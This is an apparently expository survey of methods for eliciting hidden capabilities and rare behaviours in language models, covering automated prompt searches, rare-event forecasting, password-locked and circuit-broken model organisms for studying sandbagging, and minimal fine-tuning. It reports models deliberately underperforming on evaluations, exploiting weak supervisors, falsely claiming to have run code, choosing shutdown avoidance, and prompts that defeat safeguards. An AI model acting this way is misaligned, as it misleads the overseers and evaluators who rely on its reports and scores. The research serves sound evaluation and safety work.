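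When a model uses tools, it is often impossible to separate the network's contribution from that of the tools. If a model looks up a fact on the web, the fact may not have been stored in the network, but the network still had to write a suitable query and pick out a reliable result. It seems most accurate to say that the system can answer the question and the network can use a search engine.

People who worry about misuse can reply that it hardly matters how much of the skill is in the model and how much is in the harness, since a hospital whose records have been stolen is harmed either way. On this view, an evaluator should test the most capable combination of model and harness that an attacker could realistically put together.

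I think this reply is right about risk, but it needs a limit, because a model combined with a team of expert hackers can also break into a hospital.

Evaluators can judge what a model adds by comparing the full system with what the same people and software could do without the model, or with a weaker one. The number of people who could assemble the system also matters. Any developer can turn on two API settings, but few attackers can spend months building a harness for one kind of target.

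Whether an ability comes from the model or the harness still matters for predicting where it will work. An ability that comes mostly from the model should carry over to new tasks and other harnesses, while one that comes from a handcrafted harness may disappear when the task changes, as it did for Opus 4.6. To find out which it is, an evaluator has to test the model and harness together on tasks the harness's builders have never seen.

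## Unusual prompts: behaviour that ordinary inputs do not trigger

Rewording a request can also bring out new behaviour, even without extra tools or a larger budget. Chang and Bergen's *Language Model Behavior* reviewed more than 250 studies of language models that had not been fine-tuned for particular tasks. The models had basic abilities in grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, but these were sensitive to the specific input and to surface features of the text.

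Changing one word of a prompt can shift the probability of every token that follows. Most of these shifts are too small to matter, but when two openings for an answer are about equally likely, a slight change can determine which one the model produces, and the rest of the answer builds on that opening. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an English prompt about an overcrowded lifeboat, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian. After the first few words of Russian, more Russian was likely, but the researchers do not know why the answer began that way.

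A test set covers only a tiny part of the ways a request can be worded. A request with ten places where the writer could choose among three phrasings has 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 versions, and an evaluator with a thousand prompts for a whole subject will try very few of them.

### Abilities and faults that users found first

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was OpenAI's vice president of research while it was developing GPT-3. At a conference in early 2023, he said that OpenAI had found abilities it did not expect during training, such as speaking Italian and programming in Python. After the release, the company learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a news report in which Amodei said you have to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some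 of what a model can do. He worried that a developer could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

In *Improving AI*, a published conversation (Amodei and Midha, 2023), Amodei said the Python programs had surprised him because OpenAI had done no work on programming and only about 0.1% to 1% of the text it had collected from the web was Python.

Users found faults too. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot gave some testers bizarre replies and told one user to leave his wife. The radio station WFAE (2023) quoted Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi as calling these cases "literally a handful of examples out of many, many thousands". By then a million people had joined the test. Microsoft responded by limiting how many questions in a row people could ask on one topic, which kept them from entering some of the inputs that led to such replies.

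Newer models still surprise people in this way. *Rare LLM behaviours*, a list that readers of the LessWrong forum can add to, includes the tendency of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 models to mention goblins and gremlins.

In Amodei's story, a plain request for a website may well have been enough to reveal GPT-3's ability, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI had tried one. The story therefore does not show that the ability was hard to bring out. Abilities are harder to find when a plain request does not reveal them.

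### When a plain request fails

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) produced such cases in small image generators. They trained the models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, a combination of size and colour the models had never seen. The prompts were lists of numbers that specified the colour and size.

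At many points during training, the researchers compared the plain prompt with two other ways of getting the picture. The first, which they call overprompting, exaggerates the colour in the prompt, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to a stronger blue, (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). The second, a latent intervention, adds or subtracts the internal numbers that correspond to a concept such as "blue" while the model is generating the picture.

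Both methods worked consistently across five training runs from about 6,000 steps. With plain prompts, some runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and the others never did. A tester who used only plain prompts would have missed the ability for about 2,000 steps in the runs that eventually succeeded and for the whole experiment in the rest.

Neither method worked before about 6,000 training steps, and both began to work at about the same point in every run, which suggests that they were not simply pushing the model into drawing something blue. Park and colleagues also took the part that converts the prompt into internal numbers from a fully trained model and put it into earlier versions. In runs where plain prompts eventually worked, this made them work at about the point where the other two methods had started to. So by then the model could already combine the concepts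 and mainly had to learn to connect the prompt to them.

Whether the model already had the ability depends partly on how we define the ability. Park and colleagues compare the model to a bilingual person who normally speaks only one of their languages. But someone who asks the model for small blue circles might argue that the ability includes understanding the request.

Incomplete descriptions in the training data made plain prompts less reliable. In another experiment, the researchers hid the colour in half of the prompts for one kind of training picture. Overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while plain prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

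A similar gap appeared with photographs of celebrities. After two million training steps, a model asked for a woman with a hat still tended to draw one without a hat. It could produce the hat with a latent intervention, and accuracy with that intervention had begun to rise after about 500,000 steps.

Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general acquire hidden capabilities suddenly and before plain prompts can bring them out. They call this a hypothesis, since most of their evidence comes from 32-by-32-pixel images of coloured shapes. They did not test language models. A latent intervention also requires access to the network's internals, so a customer could not try one through a chat window.

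### Searching for prompts automatically

Researchers can use one language model to write unusual prompts for another. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained "investigator" models that receive a description of a behaviour and write varied prompts intended to produce it. When the goal was to make the target model state falsehoods, the investigator models succeeded 85% of the time. Some prompts found this way also defeat a model's safeguards.

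Training an investigator to find very rare behaviours is difficult because the usual method, reinforcement learning, rewards the investigator only when the target model shows the behaviour. If thousands of attempts in a row fail, they all earn zero reward, and the investigator cannot learn which came closest.

Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tackled this problem in a 2025 report called *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. As Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains, they take sample answers from a separate model and use them to calculate a smoother reward, which they call the propensity bound. Bounds of this kind usually have the form

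log Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y*|*x*) *s*(*y*) ≥ Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *q*(*y*) [log *s*(*y*) + log *p*(*y*|*x*) − log *q*(*y*)].

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* an answer. The target model gives that answer with probability *p*(*y*|*x*), the separate model gives it with probability *q*(*y*), and *s*(*y*) scores how clearly the answer shows the behaviour. The left side is the logarithm of the target's average score, which is hard to measure if the behaviour almost never appears. The right side can't exceed the left and is easier to estimate, because the separate model can produce answers that show the behaviour. Suppose the target would give such an answer one time in a trillion after one prompt and one time in a billion after another. Neither prompt would produce it in any practical number of attempts, but the bound would be higher for the second, so the investigator would learn to write more prompts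 like that one.

To calculate *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability that a model produces output *y* given prompt *x*, researchers need the model's token probabilities, which the big providers' APIs mostly do not return. Transluce searched open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. According to the summary on *3b1b Talent*, a careers page run by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, the search found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

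*WeirdChat*, published in July 2026, is a much larger catalogue, with more than 1,300 patterns of prompts and over 175,000 annotated transcripts covering six open-weight models. Chowdhury and colleagues used two kinds of search. One had access to the model's internals and gradually changed prompts to bring them closer to a behaviour, while the other generated and tested large numbers of prompts without that access. In one example, when a user who had spent three hours scrubbing a kitchen floor asked about grout cleaner, a model called Inkling added a sexual advance to its cleaning advice.

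An AI judge, Gemma 4 31B, decided whether each answer showed the behaviour by answering a list of yes-or-no questions. Automated searches tend to exploit any gap in such a list. An early version for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as showing the behaviour, so people reviewed examples and the researchers revised the questions until the judge's labels consistently matched the human labels. Gemma 4 31B was also one of the six models under study, so it judged its own answers too.

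After finding a prompt, the researchers sampled many more answers to it. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of the answers and others consistently. These rates apply only to the prompts in the catalogue. Real users may never write some of these prompts, including ones that trigger a fault every time.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for prompts that trigger three behaviours in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The search found prompts that led the model to claim it had run code when it had not. It found none that made the model lash out at the user, after about a million attempts, or recommend hard drugs, after about 920,000. An initial test with 50 prompts per behaviour did not reveal this difference, because the model's average score was at most 1 out of 100 on all three. Kane and colleagues later checked the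 three findings by fine-tuning the model.

### What it means to see nothing

The formula for repeated attempts also gives the chance that a set of independent tests will trigger a rare behaviour. If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 inputs, 1,000 tests have a 1 − 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 9.5% chance of triggering it. In ten million uses, it would occur about 1,000 times on average.

An evaluator who never sees the behaviour in *N* tests can still estimate how common it could be. If it occurs on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the true rate were above 3/*N*, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing nothing.

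| Tests without a sighting | Chance that this many tests would show a 1-in-10,000 behaviour | Highest plausible rate (3/*N*) | Cases in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% | 0.003% | 300 |

The bound applies only to inputs like those tested. A thousand clean answers to single questions in English are weak evidence of how a model will answer questions in Greek or behave in long conversations, such as those in which GPT-4o got worse after several turns.

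Repeating the same prompts may not help an evaluator find a rare fault. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 triggers a fault every time and the others never do. With 1,000 different prompts, an evaluator has a 9.5% chance of finding the fault. With 100 prompts asked ten times each, the chance is only 1%, although both tests produce 1,000 answers. If every prompt instead had a 1-in-10,000 chance of triggering the fault each time it was asked, both tests would have a 9.5% chance of finding it.

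For a million failed attempts to make Qwen lash out, the formula gives a maximum rate of three in a million. This isn't a bound on ordinary use, because the attempts were not a random sample of what people type. The search was designed to trigger the behaviour, so it should be a harder test than a million ordinary questions. However, it tried only single prompts, and it may rarely generate the kind that would work.

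### Forecasting from near misses

Counting how often a behaviour appears treats all harmless answers alike, although some prompts may have come much closer to triggering it than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to predict how a model will behave when many more people use it. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. When the behaviour is a specific answer, they can calculate this chance from the model's token probabilities, even if it is far too small to measure by sampling.

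Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. It is roughly what one would expect from the worst of *n* prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). If the highest scores follow a common pattern from the statistics of extreme events (the tail of a Gumbel distribution), then

log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*,

where *ψ* is the score for *Q*(*n*), and *a* and *b* are constants. The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger values of *n*.

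The line means that −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, the one-in-100 prompt might have an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the one-in-1,000 prompt 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third again gives 10<sup>−2.67</sup> for 10,000 prompts, and doing so once more gives 10<sup>−1.78</sup>, or about 1 in 60, for 100,000. The evaluator would probably have seen no harmful answers in the test, but could predict that the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce one fairly often.

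Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote as many as 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from a small subset of the requests and compared the forecasts with results from the rest. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability.

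Across all the test sizes, 72% of forecasts came that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

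In most of these tests, the researchers looked for one exact answer, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked for a keyword. The forecasts were more accurate in that experiment, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude.

A harmful answer can also be likely across many prompts when no single prompt is likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)<sup>100,000</sup> ≈ 86%. An evaluator who looked only for prompts that reliably cause harm would find none.

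The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down. The predicted highest probability of the bad choice differed from the actual one by 0.05 on average. The average difference was 0.14 on questions where no system prompt in the test set made the bad choice the more likely one. Developers most need a forecast in these cases. Multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

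The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Going from a thousand test prompts to a billion uses is a millionfold increase, and nobody can check a forecast over that range before release. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend that far, but it was fitted to only ten points, and a small error in its slope would throw the forecast off more the further the line is extended.

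A search avoids this extrapolation, but Jones and colleagues note that it may find prompts too unlikely ever to come up, or miss common ones because it covers the wrong inputs. Schwettmann suggests estimating how likely a situation is by measuring behaviour on real user data or by building realistic simulations of users. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at AISI, takes a related approach and estimates how much each of 12 features of a model's environment affects its tendency to take unauthorised actions.

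Jones and colleagues also assume that people will send the same kinds of prompts after release as in the test, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt. This assumption is especially doubtful for a useful or dangerous ability, because people share prompts that work. If one prompt in 10,000 brings out such an ability, the estimate of 1,000 appearances in ten million uses will be too low once somebody posts the prompt online.

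## Capabilities locked on purpose: testing which methods recover them

When a million prompts fail to bring out a behaviour, as in the search for prompts that make Qwen lash out, the search may have been too weak or the behaviour may not exist. Researchers can remove this doubt by hiding an ability themselves. They train a model to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password, check that the password works, and then try to recover the ability without it. The model's score with the password is the target for an elicitation method.

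Researchers call these models "model organisms" because they were deliberately given a known trait for study. Most of the work aims to prepare for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it can. A developer might train a model to sandbag, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from inspectors, or a model might sandbag to pursue its own goals.

### Making the lock

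Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. In their terms, a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do the task well. A prompt that asks for a translation in the style of a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the skill. A capability is hidden from anyone who does not know a prompt that works.

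To lock a model's programming ability, the researchers needed good and bad answers to the same problems. The good ones came from a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters, which they had trained further on GPT-4's solutions. The bad ones came from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. They then trained a fresh copy of the DeepSeek model on both:

training set = {(*x*, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + *x* + password, strong answer)},

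where *x* is a problem. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Of the prompts paired with weak answers, 80% contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", presumably so that the model would not respond to just any added sentence.

Greenblatt and colleagues made similar locks for competition maths, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and critiques explaining what is wrong with a piece of code.

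### One example or several hundred

To recover the abilities, the researchers first fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password. For tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, while MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred. The researchers suggest that a whole program gives the model more to learn from than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

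When the examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but did not reach their scores with the password, however many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues think this result weakens the conclusions one can draw from tests like Anthropic's, which checked Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude. The examples also have to be of a kind the model can imitate. The critique model never reached its full score when fine-tuned on reference critiques, but it did when fine-tuned on critiques from the strong model.

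An evaluator may not need examples from every part of a task. After fine-tuning on 512 examples from one part, the models usually did about as well on the other parts as if the examples had covered them all. This worked even when each part had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

Some of the recovery may come from further training itself. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that further training can weaken a lock even when the examples are bad.

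### Rewards instead of examples

Evaluators who cannot produce good answers may still be able to recognise them, in which case they can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times.

As with the investigator models, reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If 5% of the locked model's answers are right, a round produces about 32 correct ones, which make up half of the 64 used for training. If only one answer in 10,000 is right, the round has a 94% chance of producing none, in which case the model trains on 64 wrong answers picked at random. In the experiments, reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in programming and critiques. It did worse in maths, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which hardly ever solves such problems.

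Greenblatt and colleagues could check the answers reliably, which is not always possible. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) used weaker AI models to supervise sandbagging models on maths, science and programming. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the models to exploit the supervisor's mistakes instead of giving better answers. Fine-tuning alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked, because fine-tuning got the model to start trying, which gave reinforcement learning successes to reward. The combination recovered 88% to 99% of full performance even with a small Llama-8B supervisor, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. The method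 works only if the model cannot tell training from ordinary use.

### A lock that is harder to open

Ordinary password locking trains only what the model writes. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) added a second stage based on circuit breaking, a technique that pushes a network's internal activations away from their original state. In the resulting models, a missing password changes both the activations and the answers.

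Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering. Steering changes a network's internal values while it runs, much like Park and colleagues' latent interventions. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both kinds of lock, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the circuit-broken lock. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the necessary access. They also found signs that combining methods helps.

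*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for several methods on these four locked models. Each is a version of Mistral, either the base model or one trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without the password. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

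| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
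| Trained adjustment to selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Both prompting methods worked on the ordinary locks, but neither raised the circuit-broken instruct model's score much above guessing. On the circuit-broken base model, a prefilled answer raised the score to about 61%, but an evaluator who had tried only solved examples would have concluded that the model had almost no relevant knowledge.

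Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the ordinary locks, which seems to contradict the recommendation to prefer it. This is probably because it was given too few examples. Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main comparison of fine-tuning methods, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to unlock multiple-choice answers.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, offer an explanation of why circuit-broken locks resist steering. They locked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in four ways, using a written instruction, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or circuit breaking. For each lock they found the average difference between the network's internal values when it answered properly and when it underperformed. They then ran the locked model and, at a single layer, reset its position along that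 direction to the proper value. They measured recovery as

*R* = (*a*<sub>edited</sub> − *a*<sub>locked</sub>) / (*a*<sub>honest</sub> − *a*<sub>locked</sub>),

where each *a* is an accuracy. If a lock lowers accuracy from 90% to 20% and the edit raises it to 83%, then *R* is 63/70, or 0.9.

The edit recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 models with the first three kinds of lock, and the median recovery was 96%. It failed in all 15 circuit-broken models. According to Tan and colleagues, early layers in models with the other locks encode a signal to underperform along one direction, and a later layer uses that signal to determine the answer, so an edit between those layers works. In a circuit-broken model, many consecutive layers alter the whole internal state, so there is no single place to intervene.

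The researchers could open the circuit-broken locks by saving the internal values that the password produces and feeding them back in during a run without it. This is mathematically equivalent to typing the password, so full recovery was expected. But the values from a wrong password, DEPLOYMENT-0000, worked as well as those from the real one, DEPLOYMENT-7731. During training, each question appeared with either the right password or none, so the model may have learned to respond to any text of that general form rather than to the exact password.

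### Switching off attention heads

The last row of the table comes from a method that Niyigaba and colleagues borrowed from brain research. It works on attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another.

1. Run the model on 400 MMLU questions twice, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with a prompt that encourages wrong answers, and record the output of every head.
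2. For each run, draw a network that connects the 25% of head pairs whose outputs vary together most strongly.
3. Sort the heads into groups with many internal connections. For each head *i*, calculate Δ<sub>*i*</sub> = *k*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>S</sup> − *k*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>H</sup>, the change in its connections to its own group between the honest run (H) and the sandbagging run (S), as a share of all the connections it could have.
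4. Pick the heads that lost the most connections and set their output to zero just before the model answers.

The average share of connections within groups fell under sandbagging in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming the groups. It fell by only 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, but rewording the honest instruction never changed it by more than 0.24 points.

Switching off the selected heads had a much larger effect. Mistral-24B's MMLU score under the sandbagging prompt rose from 24.3% to 53.0%, while switching off the same number of random heads gave a score of 22.4%. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 27.3% to 64.8%. The gain varied with the test, however, and was only 12 to 18 points for Mistral-24B on all 13,228 MMLU test questions. Accuracy under the honest instruction fell by at most 1.25 points across the 16 combinations.

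In a second version, the researchers replaced the zeros with a small adjustment trained on four correct examples. They compared this version with existing methods on MMLU, school science questions from ARC-Challenge, and WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. These are the MMLU scores, in per cent, for models prompted to underperform.

| Model | No elicitation | Prefilled answer | Five solved examples | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Trained adjustment to heads |
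|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 30.8 | 15.6 | 64.9 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 57.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 42.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 27.8 | 20.0 | 74.5 | 76.8 |

The trained adjustment also beat LoRA for every model on the other two benchmarks, by about 2 to 15 points. But for Qwen, putting five solved examples in the prompt worked better on MMLU, and that requires only a chat window. Full fine-tuning of Qwen also overtook the adjustment on MMLU when both had 16 examples (73.8% against 71.5%). The adjustment's clearest advantage is consistency. With four examples, its MMLU score on Qwen had a standard deviation of 1.3 points over five trials, compared with 19.3 for full fine-tuning.

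Most of these gains come from models that were following an instruction to do badly, and an evaluator could delete that instruction. On the models with trained locks, switching off heads added at most 1.35 points to what prompting achieved. The method also needs a run in which the model shows at least some of its ability, to compare with the run in which it does not. Niyigaba and colleagues used prefilled answers to get this run without relying on the password. Tan and colleagues also needed a run of proper answers, and they leave removing that requirement to future work.

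### When the evaluators do not know which model is locked

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew their model had a hidden ability. The AI Security Institute held an exercise in which one team prepared five models, some trained to underperform, and another had to identify which ones. Training on a single correct example from the test restored full performance in every underperforming model, which is the most useful result for evaluators. But this training sometimes improved ordinary models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second team classified one of the five models correctly before it could train them and two afterwards.

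An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do, not why it did badly, can accept that weakness and use the score after training. However, the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that outside testers often cannot train the model, and that it may be hard to write an example of a perfect answer for open-ended tasks.

### Artificial locks and natural ones

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why an ability locked by brief fine-tuning may be easier to recover than one hidden in some other way. The lock may be a simple rule about the password, while real abilities may depend on context in more complicated ways. The strong skill may also be unusually easy to elicit because the researchers have just trained the model to show it. They tested part of this concern on very small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Unlocking models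 that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many examples as unlocking those locked afterwards, although the number was still small.

Deliberately locked capabilities can also be harder to recover than ones nobody tried to hide. Hofstätter and colleagues designed their locks to resist elicitation, whereas a better prompt may be enough to recover a capability that was never locked.

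Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied knowledge that the models' developers, not the researchers, had suppressed. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and the models' answers about them are often false but sometimes true. The researchers asked two Qwen models 90 questions on such subjects and counted how many of more than 1,500 established facts appeared in the answers. Over ten answers per question, the smaller model gave 26% of the facts by default and 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honesty. Since those examples contained nothing about the censored topics, the facts must already have been in the network.

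Simple methods did well here. The best included putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt, and presenting the question as plain text to continue instead of as a chat. Both also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. But starting a message in the user's place and letting the model finish it, which had worked on artificially trained models, made the answers less honest than doing nothing. A method's results on artificial locks therefore may not predict its results on natural ones.

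This test has its own bias, because Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully over those it always refused. It also has no password, so nobody knows the highest possible score. The 27% of facts that the model never revealed may still be hidden, or it may never have learned them. No method eliminated all false answers.

For similar reasons, 28 successes in 33 attempts do not give Tan and colleagues' edit an 85% chance of revealing the next hidden ability. The 33 models are variations on three networks and three kinds of lock, all tested on school science questions with known answers. An evaluator looking for an unknown ability may not know which task to test, and if the ability exceeds that of human experts, nobody can write the correct examples that made fine-tuning so effective. The failures are a better guide to other models. If a method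 cannot recover an ability known to be present, as steering could not from the circuit-broken models, then finding nothing with that method in another model is weak evidence that no ability is hidden there.

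## Fine-tuning: telling a hidden capability from an absent one

The researchers who built password-locked models knew the ability was there because they could type the password, but they can't check an ordinary model this way. If an ordinary model scores 20% on a hacking test and 80% after fine-tuning, the training may have elicited an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. The difference matters for safety because an existing ability may take very little data and money to bring out, while teaching a new one usually takes more of both.

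A model's scores before and after fine-tuning can't show whether a capability was hidden or absent, since they would look the same either way. The amount of information the model needed from fine-tuning is a better clue. Reminding a chess player of an opening takes one sentence, but teaching it to somebody who has never seen a chessboard takes much longer. Researchers have tried both to limit how much information fine-tuning provides and to measure it.

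### Training only a few parameters

One way to restrict the information is to train only a few of the model's parameters, also called weights. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues trained only a few randomly chosen parameters and compared the result with full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter. If a model's score rises from 40% to 60% with a few parameters trained and to 80% with all of them trained, training the few recovers 50% of the performance gap.

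Training 10 to 100 parameters, out of the billions that language models typically have, recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Recovery rose with the number of trained parameters along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, and this pattern held across task types, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. The parameter counts are upper bounds, because a better choice of parameters might achieve the same recovery with fewer.

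Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 3,200 bits, the same as 400 characters of plain text. Nobody could explain reading comprehension or arithmetic to a complete beginner in 400 characters, so most of what the model needed must already have been in the network. The argument is weaker for a simpler task like noughts and crosses, because its rules fit into 400 characters and a model could learn them from scratch with an equally small change.

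In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. Each number sets the strength of a change to the network, and the researchers fixed the direction of each change at random before training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%.

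Fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on example solutions raised the score only to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to learn to reproduce every detail of an example solution, including many that don't matter, such as its exact wording. A reward for a right answer carries at most one bit of information, but that bit is about whether the attempt worked.

The 15-point gain may overstate the effect of training 13 parameters. A table in the same paper, which takes its starting scores from other researchers, lists the model at 88.2% on GSM8K before training, which would make the gain less than 4 points. The starting score evidently depends on the test setup, so part of the 15 points may come from the model learning how to answer. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. Across six maths benchmarks, the model averaged 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained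 parameters and 55.2% with full training, so training 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of the gain from full training.

Morris and colleagues think the network may already have had the knowledge, and that training only had to change the style of its answers, perhaps by making them longer. They also mention evidence that Qwen models saw similar problems during their original training. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to do equally well. All the tasks were mathematical, so the findings may not apply to chemistry or hacking.

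A tiny change can still take a lot of computation to find. Each run on GSM8K went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts per problem each time, for a total of 90,000 answers. But once somebody has found the 26 bytes, they are easy to share, and anyone with the same model can use them.

### Deciding what counts as already there

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to deal with the noughts-and-crosses problem. They define the complexity of a task *T* at a score *δ*, written *C*(*T*<sub>*δ*</sub>), as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score. They write *C*(*T*<sub>*δ*</sub> | *θ*) for the length of the shortest program that reaches it with access to a model's weights *θ*. The information the model contains about the task is the difference:

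*I*(*T*<sub>*δ*</sub>; *θ*) = *C*(*T*<sub>*δ*</sub>) − *C*(*T*<sub>*δ*</sub> | *θ*).

A program that plays noughts and crosses can be short with or without a model, so a short program that uses the model is little evidence of what the model contains. A program that solves school maths problems without a model would probably have to be very long, because it would have to interpret ordinary language. With a model, 4,358 bits (545 bytes) were enough to bring Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. The unmodified pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

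The shortest useful programs put a compressed prompt in front of each question. Longer ones fine-tuned the model on a small set of compressed examples, and the longest contained a trained adapter, a set of weights added to the network. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, even in theory, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report only the shortest they found and do not estimate *C*(*T*<sub>*δ*</sub>).

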